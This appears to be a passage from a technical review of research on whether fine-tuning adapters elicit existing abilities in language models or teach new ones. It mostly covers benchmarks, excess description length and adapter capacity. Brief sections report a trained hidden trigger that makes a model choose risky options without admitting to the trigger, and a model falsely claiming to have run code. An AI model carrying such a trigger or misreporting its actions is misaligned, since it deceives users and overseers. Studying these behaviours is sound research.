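| Task | Always giving the commonest answer | Base model | Constant vector | Rank-8 LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia (topic of an article) | 7.1% | 51.1% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| AG News (topic of a news story) | 25.0% | 63.8% | 90.0% | 89.6% |
| HellaSwag (best ending for a passage) | 25.7% | 63.2% | 83.2% | 84.1% |
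| MMLU-Pro (hard questions in 14 subjects) | 11.2% | 30.8% | 42.3% | 43.1% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 26.8% | 88.8% | 91.0% | 91.0% |

The two topic tasks supply about 35% of the total gain over the 17 tasks. Models that answer 89% of school science questions correctly can presumably tell an article about a company from one about a plant. They more likely lost marks because they didn't use the labels the scoring required. If so, much of the gain on these tasks comes from learning how to answer.

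Examples in the prompt give a rough idea of how much format matters. On four of the tasks, Gröger and colleagues put four solved examples before each question to show the models what an answer should look like. Accuracy rose by about 7 points on average, while LoRA adapters trained in the same runs gained about 17, so format could account for around 40% of the gain on those tasks. The estimate is rough because examples can teach more than format and can also confuse a model. In one run, accuracy on AG News fell by 26.7 points.

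A general habit, such as answering briefly, can't be the main explanation. It would have helped on several tasks, but a vector trained for one task lowered accuracy on the other 16 by 0.4 points on average, the same as a random vector of equal size. A habit specific to one task's labels would still fit this result. The clearest test would be to count how many of the base models' wrong answers contained the right choice in the wrong form.

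A format gain is a reason to believe the ability was already there, as with the GPT-OSS models that learned to express existing knowledge after training on Arabic. But it limits the general claim that adapters mostly bring out existing abilities, because they will seem to do so on any set of benchmarks that mostly contains questions the base model could answer in another form.

Pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B provide better evidence that some of these abilities were real but hidden. After 105 billion tokens, neither kind of adapter raised HellaSwag accuracy above what the model would get by always giving the most common answer. After 449 billion, the base model still scored only 28%, but a constant vector raised it to 71% and LoRA to 75%. The same training had failed on the earlier checkpoint, so the later one must have contained something the training could use, though it barely showed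 in the model's ordinary answers.

### Ciphers and lookup tables

The cipher and lookup tasks test whether a constant vector can add new information. In the cipher task, the model replaces the first letter of the input using a fixed, arbitrary substitution. In the lookup task, it answers with the word that an arbitrary 26-entry table assigns to the first letter. Pretraining can't have taught the model either rule. Constant vectors trained on 400 examples gave exactly the right output 80% of the time on the cipher task and 86% on the lookup task.

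A constant vector can do this because its effect on later layers depends on the input. The same vector can lead to one word when the input starts with A and to another when it starts with B. Training searches for a vector whose effects happen to match the table.

Gröger and colleagues separated looking up an entry in a table from storing the table's contents. They averaged 24 sets of constant vectors, each trained on a different table, and then trained additional vectors to hold the entries of one table. With the averaged vectors alone, the models invented an entry in 98% of their answers. With the additional vectors alone, they wrote ordinary text. With both, they returned entries from the stored table about 99% of the time.

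A constant vector can store only a limited number of table entries. As the training table grew, the number of correct entries peaked at 216 with a 300-entry table and fell to 115 with 500 entries. With a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the model still answered 95% of a 500-entry table correctly, and rank 64 did no better. Keeping only the shared component of a LoRA adapter preserved 76% of the gain with 100 entries but 14% with 500. Beyond the constant vector's limit, LoRA stores the table mainly in its input-specific component.

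The success of a constant vector therefore doesn't prove that the base model already had the information. Gröger and colleagues propose also testing the adapter on inputs that weren't in its training data. Under their test, an adapter that works on these inputs has brought out an existing ability, and one that works only on its training inputs has memorised. When they trained constant vectors on only eight of the table's 26 letters, the model correctly answered 28% of new prompts that began with those letters and 0.1% of prompts that began with the others.

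This test requires knowing which part of the input matters. Once training has covered all 26 letters, every new sentence begins with a letter seen in training, so a memorised table works on new sentences too. Learning the labels for a topic task could be similar. The model may already recognise the topics, while the adapter stores a small table that links each topic to its label. Such an adapter would both bring out an existing ability and add a little new information.

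Another experiment shows more clearly what the base model contributes. The researchers invented six rules for lists of made-up words, each rule with three possible answers. For each rule and each of four models, they used a simple linear classifier to try to predict the answer from the unadapted model's hidden states. The classifier worked for three rules, based on the first letter or the number of words, and constant vectors learned these rules. On the other three, based on the number of letters, the number of vowels or random labels, the vectors' accuracy stayed near the 33% expected from guessing.

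One rule that the vectors learned assigned answers to first letters at random, so the base model can't have contained the rule itself, only a representation of the letter that an adapter could use. On the vowel rule, rank-64 LoRA adapters scored 55% and 52% with two models, while constant vectors scored 37% and 36%. LoRA had apparently begun to learn a calculation that a constant vector could not produce, although it was still unreliable.

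It is also unclear whether the models could use such tables before training. When the researchers put the whole table and four examples in the prompt, accuracy on the cipher and lookup tasks rose by only 2 points on average. A clearer instruction might have helped, since the models may not have worked out that the first letter mattered, but the experiment doesn't show that prompting alone could bring out the skill. Even if the models could already use such tables, training on an arbitrary one is still teaching, because it supplies the entries.

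### Writing systems at an early checkpoint

LoRA succeeded where constant vectors failed on an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B, taken after 9 billion tokens of pretraining. Gröger and colleagues trained adapters to make the model answer in languages with their own scripts, such as Thai and Bengali. They trained on 160 questions with answers from the finished, instruction-tuned model. They counted a script as produced if the model used it in most of 40 new answers. They rejected very short or repetitive text but did not check whether the answers were correct.

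| Method | Writing systems produced after 9 billion tokens (of 42) | After 105 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full rank-8 LoRA | 40–42 | 42 |
| Only LoRA's shared component | 0 | 37–40 |
| LoRA without its shared component | 0 | 0 |
| Constant vectors trained directly | 7–8 | 38–41 |
| Two examples in the prompt | 6–13 | 17–21 |

At the early checkpoint, LoRA needed both its shared and input-specific components to produce the writing systems. At the later checkpoint, the shared component alone produced nearly all of them. The researchers conclude that the model acquired the ability between the two checkpoints, and that LoRA had supplied what the earlier model lacked. This is plausible because 160 answers in Thai contain a fair amount of Thai text, from which an input-specific update can learn which characters tend to follow which.

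Results from Pythia-12B, a model from another laboratory, support this explanation. When the model had been pretrained on only 2.1 billion tokens, LoRA enabled it to produce 39 or 40 of 40 writing systems, while constant vectors and examples in the prompt produced none.

But a constant vector can also fail to bring out an ability that the model has. In another comparison at OLMo's early checkpoint, the model produced 16 of the 42 scripts when given two examples in the prompt, but only five or six with constant vectors. So it could already write at least ten scripts that no constant vector brought out, unless it was copying characters from the examples. The 24 or more scripts that only LoRA produced are the best candidates for a new ability. Even for those, the experiment shows only that the model learned to use the script, which is a much smaller achievement than answering questions well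 in Thai.

### When a low-rank update acts like steering

A constant vector works like the steering vectors that Venhoff and colleagues added to base models. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* (2026) uses a simplified form of attention to examine when a rank-1 adapter has a similar effect. In attention, the query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens the model draws information from, and the value and output matrices determine what it adds to the hidden state.

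The output of a rank-1 update is always a multiple of a single direction. The paper proves that a rank-1 change to the value or output matrix therefore shifts every hidden state along the same line, whatever the data. Changing the query or key matrix alters which tokens the model attends to, so the direction of the shift depends on the text.

A shift along a fixed line can vary in size and sign, so it is less uniform than a constant vector. Adapters also usually change more than one matrix. When the researchers made all four attention matrices trainable, the query and key changes contributed meaningfully, and their effects did not simply add to those of the other two. The proof identifies a case in which fine-tuning must resemble steering, but it doesn't cover adapters in general.

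Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, make a similar comparison for the feed-forward part of a block. In many current models, this part uses three matrices to compute

W_d(φ(W_g·h) ⊙ W_u·h)

where h is the hidden state, φ is a fixed nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A small steering change Δh alters the terms inside the brackets by W_g·Δh and W_u·Δh. Small weight changes alter them by ΔW_g·h and ΔW_u·h, so the two methods can have nearly the same effect. Changing the last matrix, W_d, adds a term that steering before the feed-forward part can't reproduce but steering after it can.

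Steering can't always match fine-tuning, because the model adds the feed-forward output to the hidden state it started from. Suppose a model turns x into x + F(x), where F(x) is x for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. It turns −1 into −1 and 1 into 2. Fine-tuning can triple F, which changes these results to −1 and 4. Steering that doubles the original results gives −2 and 4, and steering that adds 2 to them gives 1 and 4. Adila and colleagues found that training fine-tuning and steering together could beat either alone, by up to 3.8%.

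Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a closer match in experiments with single-layer adapters, reported in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They studied cases in which a model learns more from fine-tuning than the training examples state. For instance, they trained Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, to choose the risky option in scenarios that didn't label which option was risky. They then tested whether the model would describe itself as risk-seeking. In other tasks, the model had to identify a city from its distances to other places, or describe a function from examples of its outputs.

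The researchers trained rank-64 LoRA adapters on one feed-forward matrix in a single layer. The vectors that an adapter added at different tokens nearly all lay along one line, even when the text was an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Random adapters showed that such similarity can arise without training. There is stronger evidence that a trained adapter acts much like a single added vector. Vectors extracted from the adapters also produced the behaviour, though less reliably, and vectors trained from scratch did at least as well as LoRA on these tasks.

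Not all the vectors were constant across positions. In the city and function tasks, the model added them only at the code name for the unknown city or function, so where they were added depended on the input. Adapters on all layers mostly failed these two tasks, so the result doesn't show that larger adapters solve them by steering.

In the most surprising case, adding the same vector to every prompt produced behaviour that depended on the input. The researchers trained the model to choose risky options only when the prompt contained a trigger. A vector added at the last token achieved nearly 100% accuracy on new examples of the same kind. The vector probably changed the queries computed by the frozen attention layers, so that they responded to the trigger when present. This explanation is supported by the fact that the trigger stopped working when the researchers restored the base model's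 queries at that token. However, neither the vector nor LoRA made the model report that it had such a trigger, so both failed the test of wider learning.

A suitable vector can be hard to find even when one exists. On the nine behaviours that Gröger and colleagues tested, trained constant vectors scored 0.68 on average, while the best vectors computed from differences between the model's activations scored 0.17. A failed attempt at steering is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks an ability. Examples in the prompt pushed the hidden state in a direction almost unrelated to LoRA's shared component, even when the resulting behaviour was similar.

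### A rank-1 adapter for reasoning

Most of these benchmarks require short answers or simple behaviours. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) used a rank-1 adapter to teach Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to reason at length. They trained the adapter on 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and compared the adapted model with a fully fine-tuned version.

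| Benchmark | Base model | Rank-1 LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

On AIME, the gap between 50% and 60% is only three problems. Full fine-tuning is also a modest baseline, because it used the same 1,000 solutions. The researchers acknowledge that training on more data might have taught the model things that a rank-1 adapter could not hold.

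A rank-1 update is small, but its effect varies with the text, because each adapted matrix multiplies a fixed direction by a number that depends on the text at each token. This adapter had 448 adapted matrices, and so 448 such numbers. Some were largest at particular kinds of text, such as the word "Wait", which often precedes a change of approach, or single-letter variables in a formula. So the adapter responded to the content of the solution as the model wrote it, unlike a vector that pushes every token in the same way.

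Removing the attention adapters lowered performance, though the model still did better than its base. Performance dropped much more without the feed-forward adapters, and on one benchmark the model did worse than its base. Ward, Riechers and Shai also tried to steer the model with individual directions from the adapter, without clear results. They saw an effect only with pushes more than 50 times the normal size, which tended to make the model write "Wait" and backtrack.

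The hybrids that Venhoff and colleagues built recovered only 11% of the accuracy gap for models trained by imitation. Ward, Riechers and Shai also used imitation, but their rank-1 adapter recovered most of the gain. Although the models and data differ, the contrast suggests that some of the unrecovered gap came from the limits of a small set of vectors. It doesn't show that the reasoning was already in the base model, because even a rank-1 adapter can store new information.

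A constant push may still be enough for some reasoning gains. Gröger and colleagues cite Sinii and colleagues (2025), who trained one vector per layer with reinforcement learning and matched the scores of fully tuned reasoning models on maths benchmarks.

### Wrappers around existing abilities

The idea that fine-tuning leaves a model's underlying abilities in place is older than these experiments. Jain, Kirk and colleagues tested it on small transformers in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2024). They adjusted the existing weights directly, without LoRA. In one experiment, they trained a model mainly to count how often the letter a occurs in a string, then fine-tuned it to count the letter b.

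Researchers arranged the fine-tuning data so that every string had exactly one more b than a. The model could get every answer right by counting the a's and adding one, and it seems to have learned to do that. It did well on test strings with the same pattern and badly on others. The researchers call this kind of small change on top of an existing ability a wrapper.

The fine-tuned model had stopped giving the number of a's, but it could still count them. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons brought the old behaviour back. A linear classifier could also read the number of a's from the model's hidden states. When the researchers retrained the model to count a's, it learned faster than a comparison model that had never learned to count them.

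They found a similar pattern in small models that wrote children's stories. Models fine-tuned to avoid plot twists quickly learned to write them again. A model that had never seen twists in pretraining took longer to learn them.

These results are good evidence that a model can stop showing an ability without losing it, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning never creates one, because Jain and colleagues deliberately put a shortcut in the data that relied on the old ability. In a related test with no shortcut and a higher learning rate, the model's attention patterns changed, which suggests it was learning a different calculation.

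### New circuits after fine-tuning

A circuit is a set of components and connections that accounts for most of a model's behaviour on a task. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for circuits before and after LoRA fine-tuning on arithmetic. They chose tasks that Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, did badly on before fine-tuning. With rank-32 adapters, its accuracy rose from 18.3% to 80.5% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300. On two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, it rose from 0.9% to 64.7%.

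The researchers estimated how much each connection contributed to the answers and kept the most important 5% as the circuit. The components in the circuit stayed largely the same during training, while the connections between them changed two to three times as fast as the components did. Fine-tuning apparently reorganised existing components more than it brought in new ones.

These changes matter for performance. The model solved 92.2% of problems about number sequences when the researchers gave larger adapters to the five layers whose connections changed most, compared with 81.7% when they chose five layers at random.

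A changed circuit doesn't by itself show that the model has learned a new calculation. In the toy model, a constant push replaces adding with doubling, and any method that ranks connections by their effect on the answer would find a different circuit afterwards. A changed circuit therefore contradicts the view that fine-tuning only strengthens the existing circuit, but not the view that fine-tuning switches the model to a calculation it already contains.

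The accuracy figures are harder to explain by switching alone. On sequence problems, the model scored 67.1% with rank-2 adapters and 92.7% with rank-32 adapters, but in Gröger and colleagues' experiments, going from rank 1 to rank 64 changed average accuracy by only about 0.3 points. If the training settings suited each rank equally well, the arithmetic adapters had to learn something more complicated than adding a constant vector. Training a constant vector on the same problems would test this directly. It would also help to test whether the base model could solve the two-step problems when made to write out the intermediate result.

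### New directions in hidden states and weights

*From Behavior to Geometry* (Wang, He and Ling, 2026) more directly challenges the view that adapters only use what is already in the model. The paper studies word-sense disambiguation, the task of working out which meaning of a word a sentence uses, and tests whether LoRA creates new directions that distinguish the meanings or only reshapes old ones. It found new directions in the middle layers, concentrated at the tokens that matter for the task.

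This shows that LoRA can add useful structure to a model's hidden states. It is compatible with the finding that a constant push accounts for most of the gain on many other tasks. The new directions seem to have been specific to the training data, because the adapted models did well on familiar kinds of text but struggled on others. An adapter can thus create a new internal distinction without giving the model a general ability.

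LoRA can also add new directions to the weights. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-1 pieces, ordered by size. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that, after LoRA training, some of the largest pieces point in directions that were not prominent in the original matrix. The paper calls these directions intruder dimensions, and full fine-tuning did not produce them.

Intruder dimensions mostly caused forgetting, although they look like evidence of new abilities. When the researchers shrank them after training, the models became significantly better at predicting text like their pretraining data and lost very little accuracy on the new task. Most of the improvement on the task therefore didn't depend on having the intruder dimensions at full strength.

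The paper concludes that LoRA and full fine-tuning change a model in different ways. Yet Gröger and colleagues found that both methods moved hidden states about equally uniformly, with average cosine similarities of 0.91 for LoRA and 0.90 for full fine-tuning. Two sets of weights can look quite different and still affect the model's answers similarly, so an unfamiliar direction in the weights is poor evidence that the model has learned to do something new.

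## Eliciting versus teaching: how much information training adds

Another way to investigate whether training gave a model a new ability is to measure how much it had to learn from the training data, since finding new directions or connections in its weights doesn't settle the question. A few examples should be enough to bring out an ability the model already has (elicitation), while adding a missing one (teaching) should take more information, because the examples have to supply it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a quantity measured in bits, the excess description length (EDL).

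### How to calculate EDL

If a model gives the correct answer a probability p, its loss on that example is −log₂ p bits. The loss is 2 bits when p is 25% and about 0.2 bits when p is 87%. The loss is also roughly the length of the message needed to send the answer to someone who has the same model, because a good code uses short messages for likely answers.

Suppose that Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. Alice sends the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions, and both of them train their copies on it. They repeat this for every answer. As the model improves, the messages get shorter. To find out how much the model learned, Donoway and colleagues add up the lengths of all the messages and subtract what the same number of new answers would cost with the finished model:

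EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n·L

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the finished model's average loss on test examples. Training may go through the data several times, but only the first pass counts towards the sum.

Suppose two models each train on 1,000 examples, and the loss of both falls from 2 bits per example to 0.2. The first model's loss reaches 0.2 after ten examples, while the second's falls steadily throughout training.

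| | Loss drops after ten examples | Loss falls steadily |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of first-pass losses | 10 × 2 + 990 × 0.2 = 218 bits | 1,000 × 1.1 = 1,100 bits |
| 1,000 × final test loss | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| EDL | 18 bits | 900 bits |

A test before and after training would give the same results for both models. EDL distinguishes them because the first model needed only ten examples to reach the same level, which suggests elicitation, while the second needed a thousand, which suggests teaching.

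### What EDL counts as learning

Donoway and colleagues use simple imaginary tasks to show how EDL behaves. In one, the labels are random. A model can memorise them, but this doesn't help it predict new labels, so its test loss stays where it started and the expected EDL is zero. If memorising makes the model overconfident, its test loss rises and EDL can be negative.

A single example can tell the learner which of many possible rules applies. For instance, the correct response to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", depending on the task. A model that can already give all three needs only one example to learn which is wanted.

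The paper overstates this point by claiming that the mutual information between a label and the rule can exceed the label's entropy. Mutual information is an average over the possible labels and can't exceed the entropy of either variable. A single surprising label can still be very informative. If only one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "yes", seeing "yes" identifies the rule and provides 10 bits. But "yes" is so unlikely that the label provides only about 0.01 bits on average. The argument about elicitation still holds, because a training example for a language model is usually a longer text that can carry many bits.

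A rule that applies to few inputs adds little to EDL. If it saves 1 bit on 1% of test examples, it lowers the average test loss by only 0.01 bits, however useful it is on that 1%.

Teaching is clearest in tasks with many separate parts. Suppose a task has 50 concepts, each training example involves one of them at random, and a single example of a concept lowers its loss from 2 bits to 0.2. EDL per example is then about 0.18 bits with 10 training examples, 0.54 with 100 and 0.18 with 500. It rises at first because the model has to see many of the concepts before it can do well on new examples. If the whole task depends on one concept, EDL per example is also 0.18 bits with 10 examples, but it falls to 0.018 with 100. Because the two tasks can have the same EDL per example at one dataset size, the trend across sizes is more informative than any single value.

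Learning the answer format can obscure this pattern. A model quickly learns to begin with "The answer is", which adds a lot of EDL in the first few examples. EDL per example then falls, as in elicitation, even if the model hasn't learned the harder part of the task. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the loss only on the tokens that contain the answer.

EDL also depends on the training algorithm. If smaller training steps made the first model need 100 examples to improve instead of ten, its EDL would be 180 bits instead of 18, even with the same model and data. EDL values are therefore comparable only when the training procedure is the same, and no fixed number of bits separates elicitation from teaching. So far, the theory covers only supervised fine-tuning.

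A low EDL doesn't always mean elicitation. Suppose an adapter memorises thousands of unrelated facts and is tested on different facts of the same kind. Learning one fact doesn't help with another, so EDL stays near zero, as it does with random labels. Only a test on the same facts, perhaps reworded, would show what the adapter had learned.

### What a nudge should look like

A nudge should teach a model something about how to write its reasoning and almost nothing about which answers are correct. The definition of loss makes this prediction more precise. A worked solution consists of reasoning r and an answer a. The model's probability of writing both is π(r | x)·π(a | x, r), where x is the problem, so the loss splits into two parts:

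−log₂ π(r | x) − log₂ π(a | x, r)

EDL splits in the same way. Suppose a base model reasons in Greek in one of every 1,024 attempts. Encoding the choice of language in the first Greek training example takes 10 bits. Once training has made Greek almost certain, it takes almost none. If the model needs ten examples to switch, the adapter absorbs at most about 100 bits about the language, plus whatever it learns about phrasing.

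The second part should be close to zero whether or not training produces a capability gain, because a model that has just read a correct solution can usually predict the answer. The useful comparison is the loss on the answer when the model writes its own reasoning. If a share q of its attempts at a problem end in the correct answer, that loss is −log₂ q. A model that succeeds 60% of the time before and after training has a loss of 0.74 bits both times, so training has added no information about the answer.

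Even this test can't distinguish a selection gain from an execution gain. Either one lowers the loss from 0.74 bits to 0.20 if it raises the success rate from 60% to 87%. The loss can also change when accuracy doesn't. If a model's success rates on two problems move from 60% each to 90% and 30%, accuracy stays at 60%, but the average loss rises from 0.74 bits to 0.94. An experimenter should therefore compare success rates problem by problem.

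*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports a result close to the predicted pattern. Training on 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1 was enough to bring out much of the reasoning performance of Qwen2.5-Instruct with 32 billion weights. The versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights gained little or got worse, although their validation loss improved. They had probably learned to predict what such solutions look like without getting better at finding the answers.

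Supervised adapters seem to store a lot of information that has little to do with correctness. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with a form of reinforcement learning at the same accuracy. The supervised adapters stored about three times as much information specific to the training data, including most of the content of secrets planted there. The reinforcement-learning adapters stored none of the secrets.

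### Evidence that elicitation needs less information

*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) measured EDL in several model families on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large share of its best performance. EDL also followed different patterns for eliciting and teaching as the amount of information grew.

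The most convincing evidence comes from experiments that change what the model knows beforehand. Donoway and colleagues describe one in which researchers first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication, and then fine-tuned it on the target task. Teaching the skill first reduced the information required by a factor of 10 to 100, and the EDL pattern changed from that of teaching to that of elicitation. The researchers knew the model had the skill because they had taught it, whereas on an ordinary benchmark they would have to infer this from the same measurements they were trying to test.

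The number of trainable parameters gives another estimate of how much information a model needs from training. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* trained small, randomly chosen sets of parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Across several tasks and model families, the recovered share rose with the number of parameters along a logistic (S-shaped) curve.

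These counts are upper bounds, since fewer parameters might be enough if they were chosen better. They also limit how much new information the training can have added. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits. That is enough to select an existing procedure, but hardly enough to describe a complicated one from scratch.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) introduced an adapter called TinyLoRA in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. It combines the main directions of each frozen weight matrix using fixed random matrices, and trains only a few numbers that control the mixture. Many weight matrices can share these numbers. Using reinforcement learning, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% accuracy on GSM8K by adjusting 13 numbers (26 bytes).

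The size of this gain is uncertain. The paper's text gives the accuracy before training as 76%, but its results table lists 76.0% for the smaller 3B model and 88.2% for the 7B model. If 88.2% is the correct starting point, the gain is about 3 points rather than 15. The results on harder problems are more informative. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, the 7B model scored 40.3% before training, 50.1% with 13 trained parameters and 55.2% with full reinforcement learning. Training 13 parameters therefore produced about two-thirds of the gain from full reinforcement learning, although the scores for the untrained and fully trained models came from an earlier study and may reflect different test conditions.

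Supervised training did much worse at this size. It reached 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, compared with 91% and 95% for reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training makes an adapter learn every token of the example solutions, including irrelevant details of wording. The reward in reinforcement learning carries little information, but all of it concerns correctness. If this is right, a tiny adapter may fail in supervised training even when the model already has the ability, because the adapter uses its capacity to learn style.

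### Shorter programs and smaller sets of parameters

EDL measures how much a model learned during one training run, but it doesn't show whether the model could have reached the same performance with less information. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) address that question by looking for the shortest program that makes a given model reach a given score. The program can contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or the weights of an adapter. Its length doesn't include the model or standard software libraries.

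A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the accuracy of the pretrained OLMo3-32B on GSM8K to 72.2%. Without a program, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Prompts gave the shortest programs, compressed training examples gave medium-length ones, and adapters always gave the longest. An adapter can therefore be much larger than the amount of information a task requires.

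Higher scores took far more information. The pretrained OLMo3-7B checkpoint needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, 67.6%. After the developers' own post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this to mean that post-training makes existing abilities easier to reach. But the post-training data included the GSM8K training problems, so post-training may also have taught the model part of the task.

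Every program length is again an upper bound, because no method can guarantee that it has found the shortest program. Finding a short program is good evidence that the model already contained most of what the task requires, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that it didn't.

A behaviour can also require training many parameters because of a model's habits rather than its abilities. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect behaviours that a model shows only in unusual situations. They trained randomly chosen fractions of LoRA adapters on examples of a behaviour, usually for 100 steps, and compared the results with those from training the whole adapter.

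Google's Gemma3-27b-it is known to express distress in long conversations. In one experiment, training 5% of an adapter brought this out about as strongly as training all of it, although in another the model needed 15% to 25%. It needed at least 25% to learn to answer English questions in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way to do so. Training 5% of an adapter produced 64% of the full adapter's effect on this behaviour, but none of the effect on recommending hard drugs or lashing out at the user.

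Gemma can surely write a sentence about birds without learning anything new, but training it to do so took more parameters because the behaviour was further from its usual output. The number of parameters needed therefore measures the distance to a behaviour as well as any missing ability. Kane and colleagues also found that the contrast disappeared when they trained too few parameters for the model to learn anything, or so many that it learned everything.

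### How much an adapter can hold

Small adapters are enough for elicitation, but LoRA adapters can also store information. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* found that they could store between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter after long training. A rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters, so at 2 bits each it can hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. With the same number of parameters, adapters on the feed-forward matrices stored at least 1.5 times as much as adapters on the attention matrices.

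*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) similarly found that an adapter can store only a limited amount of new facts. This limit rises with the adapter's rank, but lower-rank adapters store more per parameter. The paper suggests that several small adapters may store knowledge more efficiently than one large one.

An earlier paper, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024), compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. One setting used about 100,000 prompts with responses, and the other used about 20 billion tokens of ordinary text. According to the summary in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning in both settings, and rank 256 closed the gap only on the prompts and responses. Full fine-tuning also produced changes with 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter.

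Thinking Machines later found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on smaller datasets, after testing ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate in every setting. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so comparing them at the same rate will put one of them at a disadvantage. Once an adapter ran out of capacity, it kept improving, but more slowly than full fine-tuning.

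They estimate a dataset's information content from the total loss on the first pass through it, which is also the first term in EDL. For typical text this is about 1 bit per token, so the 20 billion tokens in the earlier comparison contain roughly 20 billion bits, 250 times what a rank-16 adapter can hold. This estimate overstates what the model needs to learn, because much of any text is unpredictable detail. For example, if training lowers the loss from 1.0 to 0.9 bits per token, EDL can't be much more than 0.1 bits per token. The estimate still helps explain why LoRA fell behind on the larger dataset.

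Reinforcement learning needs far less capacity because each attempt provides roughly one bit of information. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained this way, learned from about 5.3 million attempts, so it absorbed at most about 5.3 million bits. That would fit in a low-rank adapter, and Thinking Machines predict that LoRA could reproduce the result.

Donoway and colleagues report that LoRA adapters do worse than full fine-tuning once EDL exceeds about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter in elicitation, but only above about 1 bit per parameter in teaching. For an adapter with 3 million parameters, those thresholds are 30,000 to 300,000 bits and about 3 million bits. Storage alone doesn't explain the difference, because if LoRA fell behind only when the adapter was full, the threshold should be the same in both cases. Donoway and colleagues leave the reason open.

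Full fine-tuning also doesn't always beat LoRA on smaller datasets. Rathore and colleagues found that it lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's GSM8K score to 56.3%, below the scores of all five of their LoRA adapters. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it raised the model's score to 53.0%, but every adapter reached about 57%. They used the same learning rate throughout, which probably favoured LoRA.

### Adapters that add facts

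Facts are a good test of whether LoRA can teach, because a model can't work out an arbitrary fact by reasoning better. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, trained rank-1 adapters on the feed-forward matrices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They drew questions from DBpedia, a database of facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly with any of ten prompts, each containing four example questions.

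After ten passes through the training data, the adapters correctly answered all of 500 questions whose answers the model had not known before, and 98% of 3,000. For the 3,000 questions, adding ten rewordings of each raised accuracy to 99%. Adding ten facts the model already knew for each new one instead lowered accuracy to 48%.

The adapter probably had capacity left in that last case. If each answer contains 30 bits of new information, 3,000 answers contain 90,000 bits, while the adapter has about 1.8 million parameters. Pletenev and colleagues found that the known facts slowed learning, so longer training might have raised the score.

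This is teaching as defined here, with two reservations. The facts come from Wikipedia, so some were probably in the model's pretraining data, and ten prompts may not have been enough to elicit them, though this is unlikely to be true of all 3,000. The test also reused the training questions, which is a reasonable way to check whether the adapter stored a fact but doesn't show that the model can use the fact elsewhere.

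Adding facts also had drawbacks. The more new facts the models were trained on, the lower they scored on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. When some answers appeared too often in the training data, the models tended to repeat them in response to other questions, and they rarely declined to answer.

### Worked solutions to spatial problems

A procedure is harder to classify than a fact, because the base model may already be able to carry out some of its steps. In *Writing Weights or Training Them?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to teach Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model, to solve two kinds of spatial problem. In the first, an observer at given map coordinates faces north, east, south or west, and the model must decide whether a landmark is ahead, behind, left or right. In the second, StepGame, the model must combine statements such as "T is north east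 of W" to work out where one object is relative to another.

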